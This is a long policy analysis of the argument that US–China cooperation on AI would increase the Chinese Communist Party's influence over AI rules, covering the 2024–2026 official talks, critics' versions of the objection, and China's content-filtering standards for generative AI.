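# The argument that US–China AI cooperation would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence over AI rules

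## What US–China cooperation on AI consists of, and what counts as an AI rule

Some American officials, analysts and human rights groups oppose working with China on artificial intelligence because they expect cooperation to give the Chinese Communist Party more influence over the rules for the technology. They think joint talks, statements and standards would help Beijing appear to be a legitimate author of those rules and give it chances to write its own preferences into them.

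"Cooperation" here can mean anything from retired officials comparing notes at a conference to two governments ratifying a treaty. A "rule" may be a non-binding UN resolution or a regulation that lets an agency take a product off the market. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed only to a government dialogue on AI, a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, and a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons.

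### Forms of cooperation, from least to most binding

In Track 2 talks, scholars, former officials and company experts meet in a private capacity, usually off the record, and report back informally. The talks do not commit governments to anything. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, convened one such meeting with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing in October 2025. It was the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy, had semiconductors on its agenda, and led to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy regard Track 2 as a supplement to diplomacy, in which think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can keep discussing risk and crisis decisions. In their view, any consensus these participants reach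 may later support official talks.

In an official dialogue, serving officials represent each government. The dialogue commits the two sides only to exchanging views, but what officials say there counts as their government's position, and the two sides negotiate who attends and what they discuss. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions that the two governments need to settle for the new dialogue, including who takes part, how to treat open-source models, whether China gets access to American models, and how the talks relate to US export controls on AI chips.

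Incident alerts are a narrower and more practical form of cooperation, in which one government tells the other that an AI system has caused, or may be about to cause, serious harm across borders. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China says alerts could keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. An alert arrangement is more binding if it requires governments to report incidents than if it only gives them a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, but they were not required to notify each other of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents that might lead to war until a further agreement in 1971.

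Governments can also exchange testing methods. Developers and state institutes test advanced models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and two governments could compare how they run these tests without sharing the models. Such exchanges are more sensitive than conversation because a good test can reveal what its authors know about a weakness. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information. The Tsinghua scholar in AI Safety in China favours similar steps, including parallel exercises on AI risks and work on shared terms, and calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic.

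In a joint statement, the two governments endorse the same text. No court enforces it, but each side can later quote it against the other. The one clear example on AI is from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, published before the new dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached by then.

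Joint standards would go further by setting shared definitions or specifications that engineers and regulators could apply, such as a common scale for grading AI risks. No such US–China standard exists. If both governments wrote one into their domestic rules, companies in both countries would have to follow it.

A treaty is the most binding form of cooperation. It creates obligations under international law, and in the US it ordinarily needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The US and China have no treaty on AI.

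### Kinds of AI rule

For the purposes of this objection, an AI rule is anything that sets out how people may build or use AI, whether or not a court would enforce it. The main kinds differ in who makes them and what happens to those who ignore them.

| Kind of rule | Who adopts it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, through signature and ratification | Binds the states that ratify it; enforcement depends largely on those same states |
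| UN resolution | Member states in the General Assembly, or the fifteen members of the Security Council | General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations; Security Council decisions can bind all members |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body, with national delegations, governments or companies as members | Voluntary until a law or contract requires it |
| Domestic regulation | A legislature, ministry or regulator in one state | Binds by law those who operate in that state, often including foreign firms that sell there |
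| Informal norm | Nobody formally; it grows out of statements and repeated practice | No legal force; breaking it costs reputation or invites others to do the same |

Technical standards matter more than the third column suggests. A standard is a written specification, and the bodies that publish the best-known international ones, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), cannot compel anyone to use them. But World Trade Organization rules direct members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a system complies with certain legal requirements if it meets the matching European standard. A standard that engineers negotiated in committee can therefore become a condition for selling a product. China's rules on labelling AI-generated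 content, in force since September 2025, combine a regulation that requires the labels with a mandatory national standard that specifies how to make them.

UN resolutions are prominent but have limited legal force. The AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 include one proposed by the United States and one proposed by China. Both cover civilian uses, and neither obliges a government to change its law. They influence norms instead, by establishing vocabulary that diplomats reuse in later texts.

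Cooperation and rules overlap only partly. The Lima statement was both an act of cooperation and a norm about how states may use AI. An alert channel is a form of cooperation, but it does not by itself govern how anyone builds or uses a model. It would start to produce rules if the two governments agreed on which failures a developer must report, or how dangerous a model must be before the agreement covers it.

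Chinese officials have said openly that they want rules as well as talks. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). Asked a month earlier whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also has a newer venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body dating from July 2026.

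### The party-state

The objection concerns the Communist Party's influence rather than the Chinese government's because China is a party-state, in which the Party directs the state and Party leaders hold the main offices in both. Xi is the Party's general secretary as well as president. Wang Yi is foreign minister and also sits on the Political Bureau, a small body near the top of the Party hierarchy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI services, is also the office of a Party commission. An official Chinese position on AI is therefore also a Party position, and a foreign negotiator cannot appeal to a separate civil service view. Still, Chinese officials do not all agree. Ministries compete to lead on AI, and scholars at state universities publish proposals that go beyond current policy, although the Party supervises their institutions. The press is part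 of the same system. Xinhua is the state news agency and *Global Times* is a Party newspaper, so their reports are good evidence of what Beijing wants to say about a meeting but weaker evidence of what happened in it.

### Official contacts, 2024 to 2026

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the two governments had recognised a need for them. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. According to Brookings, they brought technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by agencies including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*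 infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, and that Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks produced no concrete agreement, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls their outcomes "modest".

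The Lima statement followed that November. The Geneva channel then lapsed when Donald Trump succeeded Biden. Asia Society attributes this failure mainly to how the channel had been staffed. More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026) found that gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

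Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. He and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). They took about four months to begin. By July, Quartz reported, China was asking for technical engagement rather than political talks, nearly the opposite of how it had staffed the Geneva talks.

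Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September 2026. Most of the agenda was trade. On AI, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Xinhua's account at the time described this part of the talks only as issues "relating to AI".

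The first AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments was in Geneva, though several reports give that label to these New York talks. The New York talks were the first only in a narrower sense, which headlines tend to omit. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called them the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, relaying Reuters, had described them in advance as the first under the Trump administration. Between Geneva and New York, AI moved from a channel run by security and foreign policy officials to one run by the officials who negotiate tariffs.

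Xi made a state visit to Washington days later, on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists two results on AI: a bilateral dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American fact sheet listed the same two but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want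 to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

The third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm encounter amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a more specific claim, that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports that Trump said they had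 discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its report does not specify the guardrails. The reported agreement on guardrails is best treated as unconfirmed until a text from either government supports it.

Trump and Xi are likely to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The November session and the alert channel

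As of early December, there is no confirmation that the dialogue session due in November took place or decided anything. On 8 October, a Bloomberg journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes.

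Both sides had described what they wanted from the dialogue. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two governments would use it to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. He also expected to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary of the September agreement contained neither item. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gave a fuller Chinese agenda in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposes that the two governments decide how to classify and grade AI risks, agree on the scope and procedure for reporting incidents, and include more countries' views in the discussion. It also cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been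 short in September and that the governments had left specific questions for November.

Whether the alert channel would work depends largely on the answers to those questions. Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the day after the summit that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify the threshold, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarises, warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still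 read a technical failure as an attack. Yuyuan Tantian asks for deadlines, a list of the information to share, and an explanation of what happens when a government does not report. Nothing published so far obliges either government to send an alert.

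## The objection in five premises, and who makes it

As an argument against cooperating with China on AI, the objection has five premises:

1. The AI rules Beijing wants serve the Party's power.
2. Beijing has the means to spread those rules abroad, for instance through international bodies, through exports, and through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
3. Cooperation with the United States adds to Beijing's influence, either through legitimation (other governments accept Beijing as an author of AI rules because Washington does) or through a hand in the drafting.
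4. Cooperation will not change Chinese conduct enough to make up for that.
5. Refusal would leave Beijing with less influence than cooperation would.

The conclusion is that the United States should refuse to cooperate, or cooperate as little as it can.

Without premise 3, the conclusion does not follow. Beijing might want repressive rules and be good at spreading them, but if talks with Washington do not help it do so, it will spread them just as far without the talks. In that case, by refusing to talk, the United States would give up an alert channel without reducing Beijing's influence over AI rules.

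The conclusion also fails without premise 5. Suppose the two governments agreed on a common scale for grading AI risks, and Chinese officials wrote half of it. Beijing would gain some influence. But if China would otherwise write the whole scale and offer it to WAICO's members, refusing to cooperate would give Beijing more. An American official who cared only about limiting the Party's influence would then choose to cooperate. The analysts Wong and Fedasiuk, for instance, argue for contesting international forums.

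Both premises may also hold for some forms of cooperation and not others. A hotline gives Chinese negotiators very little text to shape compared with a joint standard, so someone could consistently support a hotline and oppose joint standards on these grounds.

Much of the evidence that critics of Beijing offer concerns only China's goals and how it promotes them. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that China's proposals put state sovereignty ahead of individual rights and that exported Chinese models carry the Party's censorship. Both claims may well be right, but the article does not discuss talks between Washington and Beijing. It attributes the models' appeal partly to their low cost, which American diplomats do not control. In a July report, the New York-based group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) treats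 WAICO's launch as part of a global expansion of China's "AI control model". That is a reason to worry about WAICO, but it is a reason to refuse bilateral talks only if the talks help WAICO.

### The bad-faith version

Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* makes the fullest case for the objection. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic wrote it in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, when the Biden administration was hinting that it wanted to work with China on AI safety. Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington.

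They credit international cooperation with real gains in space research and landmine clearance, but they think it breaks down when one party uses the others' goodwill to compete with them. They see Beijing as such a party because it officially treats AI as a zero-sum contest with military stakes, and because of its record on a nuclear reactor deal, North Korea sanctions, Covid-19 and climate.

They predict that Beijing would offer to help with AI safety in exchange for easier access to American technology and data. It would help draft agreements that make American companies less competitive, sign them, break them, and then ask for more concessions in return for complying in future. Throughout, it would use its control over the economy to push global norms and standards that favour Chinese companies and leave room for human rights abuses.

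Only the drafting of agreements and the push on norms concern who writes the rules, and the article says little about how cooperation would help the push on norms. China can subsidise its companies and send large delegations to standards bodies whether or not it has an AI agreement with the United States. De la Bruyère and Picarsic focus mostly on Beijing's record of broken promises, which supports premise 4.

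The two writers say that after a refusal, "Global AI norms should be decided by democratic, market actors", with American and allied regulators ready to punish Beijing's conduct. This states who should decide, but it does not show that governments in Africa or Southeast Asia would adopt the democracies' norms if China offered them alternatives. That has been harder to assume since WAICO was founded. The writers do not rule out cooperation permanently. They say Beijing has to earn it, but do not say how it could.

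### The human rights version

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian governments, reaches a more cautious conclusion. On 2 July 2026, it urged policymakers to approach any US–China cooperation on AI with "clear-eyed caution", but did not ask them to refuse it (HRF 2026). It warned that agreeing on guardrails must not mean ignoring the Party's censorship, surveillance and repression, and that a lack of visible opposition to AI in China does not mean the public consents.

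HRF's statement appears to draw on *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), which Wang had published a week earlier. The article starts with a KPMG survey in 47 countries, in which 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. Wang does not take the Chinese figure at face value, because people who criticise official uses of AI can be punished. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected to facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later to a proposed national online ID system. Censors deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media attacked Lao. Wang concedes that the authorities tolerate some complaints, such as those about scams and lost jobs. But China has no independent unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to turn such complaints into pressure on the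 government.

American negotiators bring the demands of courts, companies and campaigners, while Chinese negotiators bring a single state position. If Washington treats that position as all of China's concerns, Wang argues, it "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". The two sides may also mean different things by "AI safety", since for Beijing the term includes protecting the regime and its ideology. An American delegation could therefore agree to wording on safe AI that Chinese officials later cite to defend censorship.

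Wang nevertheless calls some cooperation "not only desirable but necessary", given the risk of military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of control over powerful systems. So the human rights version of the objection mainly concerns what an agreement contains. Negotiators could largely meet it by keeping the text narrow, defining "safety" in technical terms and raising censorship and surveillance separately. It would hardly apply to an alert channel for malfunctioning systems, provided that the list of reportable incidents excluded things people say.

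### The Sanders panel

The most public dispute over the objection was about American law. On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, held a panel at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes and had four guests: Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and, by video link from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Some accounts wrongly describe the two Chinese guests as attending in person.

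Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry backs. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has told *Time* magazine about being "highly involved" in policymaking through national committees. Several critics called them "officials" and Sanders called them "scientists", but neither word fully describes their position as academics with official advisory roles.

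Treasury Secretary Bessent attacked Sanders's event before it began. He wrote that Sanders was inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI, and that the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. In the same post, which Domino Theory quotes, Bessent compared the invitation to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for advice on the American economy.

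Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, said Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI, just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called some of Sanders's concerns fair questions, but did not want Americans to discuss them in partnership with the Party. Fox News, which reported both comments, added that Xue and Zeng favour a larger Chinese role in writing global AI rules. Its evidence was that Zeng had called for mandatory safety frameworks and more international cooperation and had helped to write UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and that Xue had helped to set up a national AI safety body. The UNESCO work shows that Zeng has helped to write an international norm, but not that Zeng used the opportunity to write the Party's preferences into it.

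After the panel, Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, endorsed the view that the guests' presence had helped "legitimize China's AI playbook" (Townhall, *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington*, 2026). In a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter column available in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler answered "No" to the question of whether to collaborate with China on AI, and said that letting a totalitarian rival shape the technology would be the scariest future of all.

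Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has a transcript of what the two guests said. Zeng argued that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Xue called existing international efforts fragmented, rejected the idea of a US–China race, and suggested "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and protocols. Neither recommended an American bill, so on this evidence Bessent's charge that they would tell the United States how to regulate AI was overstated.

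The transcript also partly supports the critics. Asked about children and social media, Xue described Chinese internet rules as a way to keep information safe, accurate and true, and did not mention political censorship. Xue also proposed that the two countries help poorer ones build AI capacity, which has been an official Chinese programme since 2024. An American audience heard a well-informed account of Chinese AI policy in which the Party's control over speech did not come up, which is close to what HRF warns about.

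Sanders answered the criticism on the day of the event. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too, and that competition between the two countries did not rule out working together on safety (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). This is a good reply to the complaint that Americans should not talk to Chinese experts at all. It does less to answer the worry about who writes the rules, because Sanders wants Chinese participation in writing them. In a statement dated 11 May, he asked Trump and Xi to let leading scientists draw up "AI redlines" and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

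Some critics also suspect covert influence. Grogan cites a finding by the American Energy Institute that twelve groups opposed to new data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, though those donors were not necessarily Chinese. Sam Lyman, a former adviser and speechwriter to Bessent, published a report arguing that China-linked organisations were amplifying American opposition to data centres. Domino Theory found little independent investigation in the report and cited Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, who thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments Americans already made. Even if Lyman is right, his finding does not count against official cooperation, because propaganda does not depend on intergovernmental dialogue and would continue without it.

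### Whether Bessent's two positions are consistent

Less than five months after the panel, Bessent was leading the American side in official talks on AI. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the September meeting with He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, successful. Days earlier, he had said that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and the "bifurcation of our two systems", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

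Bessent had already told CNBC in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that there would probably be no such discussions if China were leading. The plan was to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent kept warning about China afterwards. In June, the secretary called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The November speech on the new dialogue, which The Straits Times covered, included a warning to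 "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Bessent objected in April to Chinese experts advising an American senator, and since May has presented the talks as a way to export American practice. These positions are consistent if the principle is that Americans should write the rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that courts conservatives, took a similar position in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), saying that the government should talk to China about AI, but from a position of strength.

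They are much harder to reconcile with Grogan's legitimation argument. If two professors speaking by video can lend legitimacy to China's approach, three presidential summits and a standing dialogue must lend far more. Anyone who opposed the panel for that reason ought to oppose Bessent's dialogue too.

Bessent's approach also relies on Beijing accepting American practice. But he now expects the two sides to *exchange* methods for testing models, and China's foreign minister wants joint discussion of global rules. A shared scale of AI risks that used some of China's wording would come close to what Bessent warned against in April. Some in Congress want to go further. In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for advanced AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues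 Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

### Three neighbouring objections

Critics of cooperation often conflate the worry about rules with three others: that cooperation leaks technology, that China would cheat, and that limits on AI would make America lose its lead. All three can be sound even if the worry about rules is not, and vice versa.

The fear of leaks is about what China can build. *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) summarises a framework by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, that would require makers of advanced chips to track where the chips are, ban Chinese chips from advanced AI data centres, and keep the trained parameters of the most capable models under American jurisdiction. These measures do not depend on who writes AI rules. Among the forms of cooperation now under discussion, the fear of leaks applies most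 to exchanging testing methods and least to a joint statement, which is much more of a worry for people concerned about legitimation.

Better verification would reduce cheating, but it would not address the worry over rules, because both sides could honour an agreement to the letter while its wording helped Beijing to justify censorship. The two complaints are also in tension, since the Party has little reason to break an agreement that suits it. De la Bruyère and Picarsic make both complaints, which is consistent if they have different clauses in mind. China could evade limits on AI development while being glad to see others adopt the agreement's norms on AI use.

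The third worry is that America will lose its lead if it slows its own AI development. This worry was behind much of the anger at Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on new data centres the month before the panel. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* connects it to rules by arguing that international rules "tend to follow power", so a country that gives up its lead gives up its say. Grogan argues the same way. But on this reasoning Beijing gains influence because America slows down, which could happen without any cooperation with China, and an alert channel slows nobody down. If rules do follow power, a seat on a panel or a line in a joint statement should also matter little while the United States stays ahead, which weakens premise 3.

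*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) shows why it helps to distinguish these worries. It gives two reasons why China favours arms control agreements on AI. The first is that China intends to cheat. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, argue that American courts would make American companies comply while the Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Their second reason is that China is behind in both models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

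They add that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They also think that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be capped. Instead, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. That policy has a similar difficulty, because it also depends on knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They partly admit this when they list ways Chinese buyers have got round existing controls.

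Dodge and Hochberg do raise the worry about rules. They describe WAICO as a chance for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance, speed up the spread of technology to itself and its allies, and shape the rules to its advantage. But they give this only a few sentences, in a section on the state of AI. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of that section and that they edited it. Their case against arms control would be just as strong without those sentences, because it depends almost entirely on their claims about cheating and the American lead. They therefore offer evidence against a treaty that limits AI development, which neither government has proposed in the current dialogue, and very little on whether talks, alerts or shared testing methods would give the Party more influence over AI rules.

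## What AI rules Beijing wants

China's domestic rules strongly support premise 1, the claim that the AI rules Beijing wants serve the Party's power. They require developers to keep political dissent out of training data and chatbot answers. Beijing's proposals for other countries support the premise much less directly. They concern access to technology far more than limits on speech, and Beijing's main political request in them is that each state stay free to govern AI as it chooses.

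### Content rules at home

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the country's main regulation on chatbots and image generators. Article 4 first requires anyone who provides or uses these services to adhere to the "core socialist values" and not to incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The values are twelve terms that the Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. These terms are too general for an engineer to work out which sentences a model should refuse to write.

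The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt, so a Chinese laboratory may train an unfiltered model for its own research.

The detail came in February 2024 from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003, sets out what a company must check before it registers a public service with the regulator. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft it, as did several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It has five checks on training data:

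1. Before collecting data from a source, the developer assesses that source. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (some translators write "illegal and negative"), the developer may not collect from it.
2. After collecting, the developer checks the data from each source again and may not train on any source that exceeds 5%.
3. The developer filters what remains with keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human spot checks.
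4. People inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole collection. At least 96% of them must be clean.
5. Software inspects a random sample of at least a tenth of the collection. At least 98% of that sample must be clean.

The 5% test applies to single sources and has no set sample size, while the 4,000-item test applies to everything the developer has gathered. A sample of exactly 4,000 passes if it contains no more than 160 bad items, or 4%. Because this limit is tighter than the one for single sources, a developer who relied on sources near 5% would fail unless filtering removed enough of the bad items. If exactly 4% of the collection were bad, a random sample of 4,000 would still fail nearly half the time by chance. To be about 95% sure of passing, a developer would need to get the share down to roughly 3.5%.

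An appendix lists 31 risks that make an item bad. Eight of them come under violations of the core socialist values:

- inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the image of the state
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence or pornography
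- spreading "false and harmful information"
- anything else that Chinese law prohibits

Another nine concern discrimination, for instance by sex, age or belief. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven involve harm to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers in fields like medicine, count in the 4,000-item sample but not towards the 5% test.

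Regulators in democracies worry about most of this list too. Only the first three items plainly protect the state from its critics, although officials could easily use "false and harmful information" and the catch-all for the same purpose. But political risks account for more of the work than the number of items suggests. The standard recommends that keyword lists include at least 200 entries for each of the eight socialist-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and it suggests no minimum for the other risks.

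TC260's standard also sets tests for what a model produces. The developer writes questions covering all 31 risks (the standard recommends at least 2,000) and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be free of those risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it ought to answer. The third set includes questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to make its chatbot give acceptable answers about Chinese politics rather than refuse all questions on the subject.

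In one paragraph, TC260-003 asks companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy and modify itself, and about AI that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. American AI researchers would recognise these dangers. But the paragraph is in chapter 4, and the mandatory assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so no company has to show that it has done anything about these risks.

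China has since turned the document into a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect that November. It keeps the 5% and 96% tests and applies the 4,000-item sample separately to text, images, audio and video. The main text no longer includes the paragraph on self-copying AI and weapons. The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which suggests that regulators select services more for their political influence than for their technical danger. The standard also extends filtering to models that run on a user's own device, where a keyword list must screen the output.

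The national standard counts a whole web domain as one source. If a reviewer judged that more than one in twenty articles on a foreign newspaper's site harmed the image of the Chinese state, the developer could not use any of the site, including its sports pages. How strictly companies apply these rules is uncertain. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that regulators can enforce its more stringent measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

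Models trained under these rules also reach users outside China. HRIC cites a July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board tested ten leading models and found that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. Some of the ten models came from outside China, so Beijing's rules cannot explain the whole gap. HRIC accepts that a model can pick up censorship from its training text without a government order.

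### Four texts with an international side

Beijing's proposals to other governments contain nothing like TC260-003. Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October, the same week Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips. The United Nations later circulated it as a General Assembly document. Any member state can request this, and circulation does not imply endorsement. China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at a conference in Shanghai in July.

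The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025), by TC260 and China's computer emergency centre, is more technical. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) judges that it is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it came with an official English translation. The most recent of the four documents, none of which is binding, is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). Chinese diplomats submitted it to a new UN forum on cybersecurity in July.

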